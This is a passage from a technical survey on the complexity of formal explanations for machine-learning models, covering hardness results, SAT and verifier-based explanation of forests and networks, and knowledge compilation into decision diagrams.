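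The proof turns a formula into a circuit whose smallest relevant set is either very small or very large. For example, if δ is 90% and the formula has 10 variables, the circuit has 7 copies of each variable and 10,001 padding features. It accepts if the formula is true when each variable takes the AND of its 7 copies, or if all the padding features are 1. The input to explain is all ones.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, we fix the copies of every variable it sets to 1. Each remaining variable is the AND of 7 random bits, which is 1 with probability only 1/128. So with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 92%, all the variables match the assignment and the circuit accepts. Fixing at most 70 features is therefore enough. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only the padding can make the circuit accept. Any set of at most 10,000 features leaves at least one padding feature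 random, so the circuit accepts at most half the time. An algorithm that was always within a factor of 100 would return at most 7,000 features in the satisfiable case and more than 10,000 in the unsatisfiable one, so it would decide satisfiability.

Wäldchen and colleagues consider proving theorems about a smaller class that leaves out such artificial circuits, but find no easy way to do this. Networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can already represent their hard instances, and they think tighter limits of this sort would defeat the purpose of using neural networks. They leave open a restriction based on the structure of the training data, which they say researchers do not yet understand well enough. I think this is the best argument for studying whole classes. A theorem needs a precisely defined set of models and, unlike "all ReLU networks", "networks that people would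 get by training on real data" is not yet precisely defined.

### New classes and global explanations

Researchers have since extended the table to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) compares single models with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Single decision trees are strictly more c-interpretable than ensembles of trees for all four queries in the table and for Shapley values. Linear models have no such gap for counting completions or computing Shapley values, because both are already hard for a single linear model.

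*Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, the same five queries are strictly easier when an algorithm can list the possible values of the features than when the features are continuous or come from a general discrete domain. Trees, tree ensembles and networks show no such gaps, so assuming that all features are 0 or 1 is harmless for them but a substantial simplification for additive models.

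A larger extension is to explain a whole model instead of one decision. In their 2024 paper, Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input. For the two-of-three model, a global sufficient reason needs all three features, because each one decides the output for some input. If the model had a fourth feature that it ignored, the global sufficient reason could leave it out.

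For trees and networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that global minimum sufficient reasons are computationally easier than local ones, even though they have to hold for every input. They also study whether a feature is redundant (in no subset-minimal sufficient reason) and whether it is necessary (in every sufficient reason). In the table below, Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for problems of the form "for every … there is".

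| Query | Diagrams: local, global | Perceptrons: local, global | ReLU networks: local, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | P, P | P, coNP-complete | coNP-complete, coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete, P | P, coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, coNP-complete |
| Redundant feature | coNP-complete, P | coNP-complete, coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete, coNP-complete |
| Necessary feature | P, P | P, P | P, coNP-complete |

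Completion counts have the same complexity in both settings for all three classes.

Minimum sufficient reasons are easier to find globally than for a single decision because a model has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and change any features outside their overlap, first those outside S and then those in S but outside T. The output stays the same in the first step because S suffices and in the second because T does, so the overlap also suffices. Discarding features one at a time therefore always ends at the minimum global reason, whatever the order. A single decision, by contrast, can have many minimum reasons. If a model accepts when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, any 10 features are a minimum reason for the all-ones input, which gives 184,756 of them. For a network, finding the minimum global reason takes one call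 per feature to a verifier, a program that checks sufficiency. Each call may be slow, but the procedure doesn't have to search through exponentially many sets.

For perceptrons, by contrast, global explanations are harder to compute than local ones. Take a perceptron with weights 4, 6, 10 and 1 and bias −9. The last feature affects the output only if the others contribute exactly 8. No subset of 4, 6 and 10 adds up to 8, so a global reason can omit the feature. With a bias of −11, the feature matters because the others would have to contribute exactly 10, which 4 and 6 do. Deciding whether a feature ever matters therefore involves the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Explaining a single input avoids this problem because the features can be ranked by weight. Bassan and colleagues see the result as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, which earlier writers had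 suggested informally.

In 2026, Bassan and colleagues extended the comparison to probabilistic explanations like those of Wäldchen and colleagues. For a single decision, fixing another feature can make the model less likely to repeat that decision. For example, the two-of-three model rejects (1,0,0). It rejects half the time when all features are random, but only a quarter of the time when the first feature is fixed to 1. The procedure that discards features one at a time can therefore stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though a much smaller subset would qualify.

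The global version averages this probability over all inputs, and the average never falls when a feature joins the set. For the two-of-three model with uniformly random inputs, it is 1/2 with no features fixed, 5/8 with one, 3/4 with two and 1 with all three. If dropping a feature takes the average below the threshold, dropping more cannot raise it back, so the simple procedure finds a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for any model, including networks and tree ensembles, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The increase from adding a feature also never shrinks as the set grows (here 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4). They use this property to get within a constant factor of the smallest global sufficient set, and prove that under standard assumptions no bounded factor is achievable for single decisions. The guarantee covers only the dataset and may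 not hold for other inputs.

### Counterfactuals that resist approximation

Finding the exact minimum change is hard for the vertex-cover network, but we can approximate it. We could pick any uncovered edge, flip both its ends to 1 and repeat until every edge is covered. This flips at most twice as many features as necessary, and on the five-cycle it flips four instead of three. For other networks, the minimum is harder to approximate. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with n neurons can guarantee a counterfactual closer than roughly ln n times the minimum distance. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

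Artelt and colleagues prove a much stronger result about a different formulation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The model h outputs a number instead of a class, and the user specifies a target. The task is to find a new input x′ that minimises

(h(x′) − target)² + λ · cost(x′),

where the cost measures how far x′ is from the original input, for example by counting the flipped features, and λ sets how much this matters. They prove that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time algorithm always gets within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible score, where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for additive tree models and for nearest-neighbour models.

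The proof for networks again encodes a formula of 3-literal clauses, with a separate input feature for every literal. For each clause, a hidden unit outputs a large number M if all three literals are 0. For each variable, another unit outputs M if the variable and its negation are both 1. The network adds these outputs, so its own output is 0 if the input describes a satisfying assignment and at least M otherwise. The target is 0 and λ is 1.

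Suppose the cost is never more than 10 and an algorithm guarantees a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Artelt and colleagues would set M to about 3,239. If the formula is satisfiable, some input scores at most 10, so the algorithm must return one that scores at most 10,485,760. Any input that misses the target scores at least M², which is about 10,492,000. The algorithm must therefore return an input that reaches the target, which gives a satisfying assignment. A larger factor needs a larger M, but the number of digits in M grows only polynomially, so the network is still quick to write down.

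The exponential factor applies to the combined score, not to the number of flipped features. With d binary features, any valid counterfactual flips at most d of them and the best flips at least one, so no valid counterfactual flips more than d times as many features as the best. The score can be exponentially far off only because it penalizes missing the target so heavily. The theorem rules out a fast method that always finds an input that reaches the target when one exists. Lacking such a method is arguably worse for users than getting a counterfactual with a few unnecessary changes.

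The theorems also assume binary inputs. Artelt and colleagues consider this realistic for applications such as predicting which employees will leave, where many features are categorical, but they say their results do not cover continuous features. According to their survey, finding the closest counterfactual for a nearest-neighbour classifier is NP-complete with binary features but takes polynomial time with continuous features and Euclidean distance.

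Artelt and colleagues call for more average-case analysis, and note that heuristic methods often produce useful counterfactuals without reaching the optimum. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues also called the worst-case focus a limitation, and their analysis of network depth was a first step beyond it. Both approaches would bring the theory closer to the models people use, but they still describe sets of models, so a bank that wants a figure for its own trained network has to run the queries on it.

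## The case for testing the trained model with solvers

A bank that has trained its model can run the query on it and see how long it takes. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Yacine Izza and others have built much of formal explainability on this idea. They translate the trained model into constraints and give these to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy them all. On this view, whether the solver finishes in acceptable time on that particular model matters more than the complexity of the model's class.

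This view is compatible with the hardness theorems. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising a subset-minimal reason is DP-complete for random forests, and in the same paper they present a tool that usually finds one for a trained forest in a fraction of a second.

### Turning a forest into a formula

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate their encoding with a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from four features.

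| Tree | Votes yes if |
|---|---|
| A | the arteries are blocked and the patient has chest pain |
| B | circulation is poor and weight is over 75 |
| C | circulation is good and the arteries are blocked, or circulation is poor and the patient has chest pain |

For a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, trees A and C output yes and tree B outputs no, so the forest predicts heart disease.

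The encoding gives each yes-or-no feature a Boolean variable. The forest compares weight only with 75, so a single variable for "over 75" covers every possible weight. A feature with more thresholds gets one variable for each interval between them. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes an implication, such as "if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, tree A votes yes", and further clauses make every tree vote for exactly one class. The last constraint requires the opposite prediction, which here means at least two trees vote no.

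Together, these constraints describe every patient for whom the forest predicts no heart disease. To check whether some of this patient's features are enough to guarantee a prediction of heart disease, we add the patient's values for those features and run a SAT solver. Any solution describes a patient with the same values but the opposite prediction, so the features are not enough. They are enough if the solver proves that no solution exists. Because the encoding is exact, the answer is a proof about this particular forest and covers every possible patient.

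### One call per feature

The procedure that discards features one at a time now becomes a series of solver calls. For the heart patient it takes four.

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked arteries | circulation, chest pain, weight | solution: the same patient with clear arteries | keep |
| circulation | arteries, chest pain, weight | no solution | drop |
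| chest pain | arteries, weight | solution: the same patient without chest pain | keep |
| weight | arteries, chest pain | no solution | drop |

The two remaining features, blocked arteries and chest pain, form a subset-minimal reason. One pass is enough because the procedure never has to revise a decision to keep a feature. The patient with clear arteries is still a counterexample no matter how many other features the procedure releases later. A model with n features therefore needs n solver calls.

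Solver researchers call this task finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. Izza and Marques-Silva can therefore use existing programs, marking the clauses for the forest as permanent and the patient's values as removable. The counterexamples are useful too. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), who present *VeriX*, a similar tool for neural networks, note that every feature in the explanation comes with a counterfactual that requires no extra computation.

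### Why the smallest reason costs more

Finding a minimum reason requires a proof that every smaller set fails, which one pass over the features does not provide. One common method collects counterexamples and records the set of features on which each differs from the input. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, because otherwise a counterexample would match the input on the whole reason and still get a different output. The method computes the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every recorded set, then uses the solver to check whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a new counterexample and the method repeats.

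Take the rule "accept if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 and 3 both are" and the input (1,1,1). Dropping features in order ended at features 2 and 3. With no features fixed, the solver might return (0,0,0), which changes all three. Any single feature hits this set of changed features, so suppose the method tries fixing feature 2. The solver returns (0,1,0), which changes 1 and 3. The method then tries feature 3, and the solver returns (0,0,1), which changes 1 and 2. Feature 1 is now the only single feature that hits every set, and the solver confirms that it suffices. This took four calls, one more than dropping features in order, but found the smaller reason.

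The number of calls can grow much faster than this. Consider the rule "accept if at least 10 of the 20 features are 1" and the all-ones input. The method has to rule out all 167,960 sets of nine features. Every counterexample changes at least 11 features, so it rules out at most one such set, and the method needs at least 167,960 calls where dropping features one at a time needs 20. (This rule is a perceptron, so ranking the features by weight would give a minimum reason immediately. The large number comes from the method, not from the model.)

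Finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both networks and forests, so a polynomial number of solver calls cannot always be enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Bassan and colleagues (2024) conclude that minimum reasons for single decisions remain infeasible to compute for networks, even with modern verifiers. Most experiments therefore aim for subset-minimal reasons.

### Experiments on forests and boosted trees

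Izza and Marques-Silva tested their tool on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 100%. On a MacBook Pro with a dual-core processor, an explanation took less than one second on average for all but three datasets. The four datasets below include two of those three.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Average time | Longest time |
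|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 2,096 | 0.03 s | 0.11 s |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s |

The forest for the letter data has seven times as many nodes as the karhunen forest, but its explanations took less time to compute, so model size is a poor predictor of explanation time. Izza and Marques-Silva report that the slowest cases have many classes. Explanations could also be long. On karhunen, about 35 of the 64 calls per explanation found a counterexample, so a typical explanation kept about 35 features.

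They also compared their tool with Anchor, a popular heuristic that selects features by sampling inputs and guarantees nothing about the inputs it didn't sample. The solver was faster on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, and Anchor's average time was 14 times as long. For forests of this kind, an explanation with a proof can therefore take less time to compute than one without.

The qualification "of this kind" matters because Izza and Marques-Silva's encoding describes only forests whose trees vote. The popular library scikit-learn builds forests that average the trees' probability estimates, so they changed its code to make the trees vote. A bank that uses the unmodified library has a model that the encoding does not describe. Izza and Marques-Silva also left out categorical features, which the library's forests cannot handle.

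Boosted trees, another kind of ensemble, are harder to encode because each leaf holds a score and the model adds the scores. Izza and Marques-Silva say that Ignatiev's earlier work on them uses SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, or mixed-integer programming. The check can also be written as an optimisation problem, in which the solver looks for the lowest total score that the fixed features allow. This suits MaxSAT solvers, which maximise the total weight of the clauses they satisfy.

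Checking whether a set of features suffices for a prediction takes more than finding the worst leaf of each tree separately. Suppose a model accepts when its total is positive, and feature 1 contributes 3 when it is 1. Two other trees test feature 2. One gives −2 if feature 2 is 1 and +1 if it is 0, and the other gives +1 if feature 2 is 1 and −2 if it is 0. The worst leaves add up to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which suggests that feature 1 alone does not suffice. But the two trees can't reach their worst leaves together, because one needs feature 2 to be 1 and the other needs it to be 0. The total is 2 for either value of feature 2, so feature 1 does suffice.

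How long a check takes also depends on the encoding. Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT encoding for random forests and got times comparable to those for boosted trees. Their purely logical encoding was much faster, so the slower times would have been poor evidence that the forests themselves were hard to explain.

### How verifiers handle a neural network

A ReLU unit either outputs 0 or passes on its weighted sum, so a solver can treat each unit as a choice between two linear cases. If the solver has not yet determined which case applies for 100 units, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Solvers that work directly on such exact encodings cannot handle large networks, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025).

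Current verifiers, the solvers that specialise in networks, start with bounds instead. They use the range of each input to compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the fixed features suffice. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the computed ranges may include outputs that the network never produces.

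For example, let x vary between −1 and 1, and let a network compute 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x) and accept if the result is positive. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds allow a result as low as −0.5. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the result is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the result is again at least 0.5, so one split is enough to prove that the network always accepts.

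This method is called branch and bound. Each half may need further splits, so the search tree can grow exponentially. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to limit the number of subproblems. Whether a check on a trained network finishes therefore depends on how many units the bounds leave undecided and how well the heuristics choose which of them to split.

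### Explanations for image classifiers

According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on formal explanations had handled only very simple networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits. VeriX makes one verifier call per pixel and works on larger networks for whole images.

It also answers an easier query, in which each free pixel may move only a small distance ε from its original value. Wu and colleagues argue that arbitrary changes are neither necessary nor realistic. But the guarantee depends on ε. For one image of a zero, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 1% could not alter the prediction, so the empty set was a reason.

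*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tries to speed up the checks by running most of them on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and replaces their contribution with a range. For example, if a neuron's output always lies between 0.98 and 1 and its outgoing weight is 2, the next layer receives something between 1.96 and 2. A set of features that suffices for the reduced network provably suffices for the original. If a check fails, the method runs the original network on the counterexample. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature must stay; otherwise, the method restores some neurons and tries again. The reduced network starts with 10% of the neurons and grows by 10% at a time.

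| Work | Images | Allowed change per pixel | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST digits | 5% | 175 s |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.5% | 854 s |
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | MNIST digits | 0.01 | 208 s, or 122 s with merging |
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 | 1,838 s, or 1,181 s with merging |
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.01 | 23,504 s, or 10,235 s with merging |

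These networks are far larger than the earlier ones. The digit classifier in the 2025 work has seven layers of 200 neurons, and a single layer of the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million weights. The rows are not directly comparable because the networks, verifiers and allowed changes all differ. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller limit for CIFAR-10 because they found that network "not very robust", so the CIFAR-10 figure depends on a limit chosen to suit the model.

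VeriX took 175 seconds on the average MNIST digit. An image has 784 pixels, so at one call per pixel, each call took about 0.2 seconds on average, although the theory allows exponential time. Wu and colleagues stopped any call after 300 seconds, so if the calls ran one after another, fewer than one call per digit can have reached the limit on average. The exponential worst case was therefore rare on the digit network.

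Wu and colleagues found smaller reasons when they started with the pixels that least affected the network's confidence. The average reason had 181 pixels, compared with 294 when they tested the pixels in random order. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, that produces smaller explanations in less time.

Competing heuristics are much faster than these methods, but their explanations are usually not sufficient. In tests by Bassan and colleagues, Anchors took about a second or less per image, and its explanations were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. Sampling seems to rarely find a sufficient set, even under the weaker definition that considers only small changes.

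### When the verifier runs out of time

If a call reaches its time limit, the standard procedure keeps the feature. The explanation remains correct, because fixing an extra feature cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, but it may no longer be subset-minimal. Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect by replacing the full search with bounds alone. Explaining a digit then took an average of 106 seconds instead of 175, and the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

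The size of an explanation can therefore reflect the verifier's limits instead of the network's behaviour. With 100 seconds per digit, the standard method of Bassan and colleagues returned an average of 409 pixels and their merging method 204, for the same network and images. Someone who saw only the 409 pixels could not tell which were needed for the network's prediction and which the verifier had not had time to check.

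De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, propose dividing the features into invariants, which the verifier has proved it can release; counterfactuals, for which it has found a change of prediction; and unknowns, for which it ran out of time. In their small example with nine features, the standard procedure returns features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier finds a counterexample only for 6 and times out on the other two. Their method marks 7 as unknown and lets it vary in the later checks, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The new explanation has four features instead of three, but the verifier has counterexamples for three of them and times out only on 7.

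They also reduce the number of calls by testing many features together. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, one call settles every feature in it. If not, repeated halving finds a feature that must stay fixed, which takes about 10 calls among 784 pixels. Finding 20 such pixels would take about 200 calls, but finding 180 would take about 1,800, more than testing every pixel separately. Their tool, FaVeX, switches between batches and single features as it runs, and reuses parts of earlier search trees.

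The largest network in any of these experiments is De Palma and colleagues' MNIST digit classifier, which has roughly 230,000 ReLUs. With changes of up to 0.25 allowed per pixel, the standard explanation for one digit covered so much of the image that they consider it meaningless. The pixels with proven counterfactuals covered a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change of digit. The method therefore produced something useful at this scale, but many pixels remained unknown, so it did not find a subset-minimal reason. The network also came from research on certified training, which produces networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. A bank that trains its network only for accuracy would lack this advantage.

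### Counting solver calls

If solvers work this well in practice, polynomial time may be too strict a standard for an explanation method, as Arenas and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on Explainer. Database theorists insist on polynomial time because databases are huge, but the tree-based models in formal explainability are often of moderate size, and SAT solvers already handle them. Arenas and colleagues therefore propose a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver as a reasonable target, alongside polynomial time.

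A minimum sufficient reason for a decision tree meets this target. Checking sufficiency is fast on a tree, so one call can decide whether a reason with at most k features exists. With 100 features, we can find the minimum in at most seven calls by starting at k = 50 and then halving the remaining range each time. Arenas and colleagues generalise this with Opt-FOIL, a part of Explainer in which a user states a condition and an order of preference, such as "fewest features first". They prove that a polynomial number of calls always finds a best explanation.

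Like the result for fixed queries, this requires a fast check of all completions. Forests and ReLU networks have no such check unless P = NP, so checking sufficiency on these models needs the solver. Finding a subset-minimal reason still meets the target, with one solver call per feature, but finding a minimum reason does not unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The target is therefore consistent with what people have managed to compute on forests.

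The weakness of counting solver calls is that it ignores how long each one takes. In the experiments of Bassan and colleagues, the standard method made 1.3 times as many calls for a traffic sign as for a digit, because the sign image has 1,024 pixels instead of 784, but it took 113 times as long. A fixed number of calls is a useful guarantee for the bank only if the bank also knows that a typical call on its own model finishes.

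### What a measured time can predict

Experiments time only a sample of inputs, so they can give a lower bound on a model's longest explanation time over all inputs, but not an upper bound. On the karhunen forest, the same program took between 0.65 and 14.64 seconds per explanation across the 200 inputs tested, and another input could take longer.

The evidence from published benchmarks is also selective. The forests had at most 64 features. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the 2025 work came from benchmarks of the neural network verification competition, and developers may well have tuned their verifiers to such networks. Researchers are also more likely to publish results for models on which their method finishes. Success with forests is therefore weak evidence of success with a large network, and even the results for networks do not transfer easily to a network with a different architecture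 or a larger ε.

A defender of solvers can reply that the bank doesn't need a prediction, because it can test its model on a few thousand past applications before using it and choose another model if too many calls time out. Each completed explanation comes with a proof, which remains valid even if the solver would do badly on other cases. This seems right to me for a bank with one forest and a few dozen features, and no theorem about all forests gives it a reason to stop using the solver. The argument is less convincing for a vendor who promises explanations for networks that customers have not trained yet, since the vendor has nothing to test.

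Even when every solver call is fast, the bank must make new calls for each applicant, although the forest stays the same. At the average time for karhunen, explaining 10,000 decisions would take 640,000 calls and almost eight hours.

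## The case for compiling the trained model once

The bank could avoid the repeated solver calls by rewriting its forest once into an equivalent form on which queries are fast, then using that form for every later decision. If queries then took almost no time, an hour spent rewriting would be recovered after about 1,300 decisions, based on the solver's average speed on the karhunen forest.

Researchers call this knowledge compilation, and Adnan Darwiche, Pierre Marquis, Arthur Choi, Andy Shih and others have applied it to classifiers. In their approach, the size of a trained model's compiled form is the natural measure of how hard the model is to explain, because many queries take time polynomial in that size.

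### Compiled forms and fast queries

An ordered decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may merge and every path tests the features in the same order, though it may skip some. We can shrink a diagram by removing any node whose branches both lead to the same node, and by merging nodes that test the same feature and have the same branches. For a fixed order, every function has exactly one diagram that these two rules cannot shrink further.

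We count completions on a diagram from the leaves up. An accepting leaf gets the value 1 and a rejecting leaf gets 0. A node that tests a free feature gets the average of its two branches, and a node that tests a fixed feature gets the value of the matching branch. The value at the top is the share of completions that the model accepts. If it is 1 or 0, the fixed features suffice to determine the model's decision. The calculation visits each node once.

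Deterministic decomposable circuits are a more general form and can be much smaller. They consist of AND and OR gates, with NOT applied only to single features, and they meet two conditions:

- The inputs of an AND gate have no features in common (decomposable).
- At most one input of an OR gate is 1 at a time (deterministic).

The two-of-three rule shows why the second condition matters for counting. Written as "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3", the rule has three alternatives that each cover two inputs, so adding their counts gives six. The correct number is four, because (1,1,1) satisfies all three alternatives and the sum counts it three times. If the rule is written as "1 and 2, or 1 and 3 but not 2, or 2 and 3 but not 1", the alternatives never overlap, and their counts of 2, 1 and 1 add up to 4. The first condition makes counting possible at AND gates. If two inputs to an AND gate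 have no features in common, any way of satisfying one can be combined with any way of satisfying the other, so their counts multiply.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the same two conditions make Shapley values fast to compute if the features are statistically independent. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) had covered the case where every input is equally likely. A Shapley value depends on the model's average output for every possible set of revealed features, and there are exponentially many sets. But the formula weights each set only by its size, so we need only the total of these averages for each size. The two inputs to an AND gate depend on separate features, so each revealed set splits between them, and independence lets us multiply their averages. At an OR gate the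 averages add, since the inputs are never both 1. One pass through the circuit therefore gives all the totals. The 2021 paper also shows that, under a mild condition, computing Shapley values is at least as hard as counting the accepted inputs, so they are hard to compute in any form where counting is hard.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason remains NP-hard after compilation into an ordered decision diagram. The trees in the dominating-set proof of Barceló and colleagues can test features from the highest number down on every path, so the proof also covers ordered diagrams. Compilation still helps because deterministic decomposable circuits allow the fast sufficiency check that Arenas and colleagues rely on, so a polynomial number of SAT calls is enough to find a minimum reason.

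Some compiled forms also give all the subset-minimal reasons for a decision in one formula. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) use the example of Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier labels her susceptible to a disease, and the "complete reason" for this decision is the formula "over 55, and either type A or overweight". The formula contains both subset-minimal reasons (age with blood type, and age with weight) and shows that a different decision requires changing either her age or both of the other features. If the inputs of every OR gate in a circuit share no features, one pass through the circuit produces the complete reason. Listing every subset-minimal reason it contains can still take a long time, because there may be exponentially many.

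### Compiling two perceptrons

Take two perceptrons with four features each. The first has weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and accepts if the total is at least 2. The second has weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and accepts if the total is at least 5. To compile them, we test the features in order and create one node for each total possible so far.

| Next feature to test | Totals so far, weights 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nodes after merging | Totals so far, weights 1, 2, 4, 8 | Nodes after merging |
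|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 to 7 | 1 |
| All | 10 nodes | 6 | 15 nodes | 4 |

For the first perceptron, a total of 2 or 3 guarantees acceptance, so the three nodes with those totals become accepting leaves. A total of 0 before the last feature guarantees rejection. The other six nodes have to stay because they all behave differently from one another.

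The second perceptron starts with more nodes but ends with fewer. Before feature 4, totals of 5, 6 and 7 guarantee acceptance. With any total from 0 to 4, the perceptron accepts exactly when feature 4 is 1, so those five nodes merge into one. Before feature 3, that feature is irrelevant when the total is 0, because neither 0 nor 4 reaches the threshold without feature 4. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 all reach it if feature 3 is 1, and otherwise the result depends on feature 4, so these three nodes also merge. Before feature 2, a total of 1 leads to this merged node whether feature 2 is 0 or 1, so only the node for 0 remains.

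Counting on the second diagram takes four steps. The node for feature 4 accepts half the completions. The node for feature 3 averages 1/2 and 1, which gives 3/4, and the node for feature 2 averages 1/2 and 3/4, which gives 5/8. The top node averages 5/8 and 3/4, which gives 11/16, so the perceptron accepts 11 of the 16 inputs. The first perceptron also accepts 11, although its diagram is larger.

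The difference grows with the number of features. The rule "at least k of n features are 1" needs k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 110 when k = 10 and n = 20. A perceptron with 20 features weighted 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288 needs at most 20 nodes, whatever its threshold. After each feature, it only matters whether the binary digits so far are at least as large as the matching digits of the threshold.

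Compiled size therefore depends on the function and not only on the size of the weights. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* with the conditions 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007. Both allow features 1 and 2 together but rule out feature 3 with either of them, so they have the same reduced diagram.

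Other weights make every diagram large. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved this in 1994 for linear rules with 4n² features in which every weight is the sum of two powers of two, and Abío and colleagues later re-proved it. Diagrams for these rules have at least 2ⁿ nodes under any ordering of the features, so a rule with 10,000 features needs more than 10¹⁵ nodes.

For many functions, the size also depends on the order in which the diagram tests the features. Suppose a model accepts an input when feature 1 equals feature 2, feature 3 equals feature 4, and so on for 20 pairs. A diagram that tests the two features of each pair one after the other needs 60 nodes. A diagram that tests the first feature of every pair before any of the second features needs 3,145,725 nodes, because it needs a separate path for every combination of the first 20 values.

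### Weights in binary and in unary

These diagrams explain why counting completions is hard for perceptrons in general but fast when the weights are small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard when the weights are written in binary and fast when they are written in unary, where 5 is written as five marks.

Before each feature, the diagram needs at most one node for each possible total. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use this to show that a linear model with n features and whole-number weights has an ordered diagram with on the order of nW nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. In unary, the model's description is at least W marks long, so the diagram is only polynomially larger than the input. In binary, a weight of 1,000,000 takes 20 digits but can add a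 million possible totals. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but we measure its running time against a different input length.

nW is only an upper bound, so a perceptron with large weights is not necessarily hard, as the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 show.

Shi and colleagues tested how much precision a trained model needs. They trained single neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images, rounded the weights and compiled the result. Accuracy was around 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten runs at five digits ran out of memory. The bound may explain this growth, since 256 weights of up to 99 allow at most about 6.5 million nodes, while weights of up to 99,999 allow about 6.5 billion.

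Rounding changes the model, so the compiled form explains the rounded neuron, not the original. The bank can solve this by also using the rounded model for its decisions, if the small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### A compiled neural network

Shi and colleagues also compiled whole networks, which had to be small and binary. Every pixel is black or white, and every neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so each neuron is a linear rule like the ones above. The first layer moves a 3 by 3 filter across the image to produce a 7 by 7 grid, the second uses a 2 by 2 filter to reduce this to 3 by 3, and a single neuron then makes the decision. They trained the networks with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with thresholds.

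The compiler turns each neuron into a decision diagram and connects the diagrams as the neurons are connected. The result is an exact circuit for the network, but queries on it can be hard because different neurons depend on the same pixels. A second step rebuilds the circuit gate by gate as a sentential decision diagram, a kind of deterministic decomposable circuit. Combining two of these diagrams takes polynomial time, but a long series of combinations can produce an exponentially large diagram.

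| Task | Accuracy | Nodes in the compiled network | Average minimum change, all possible images | Largest minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | not reported | not reported |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 | 27 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 | 13 |

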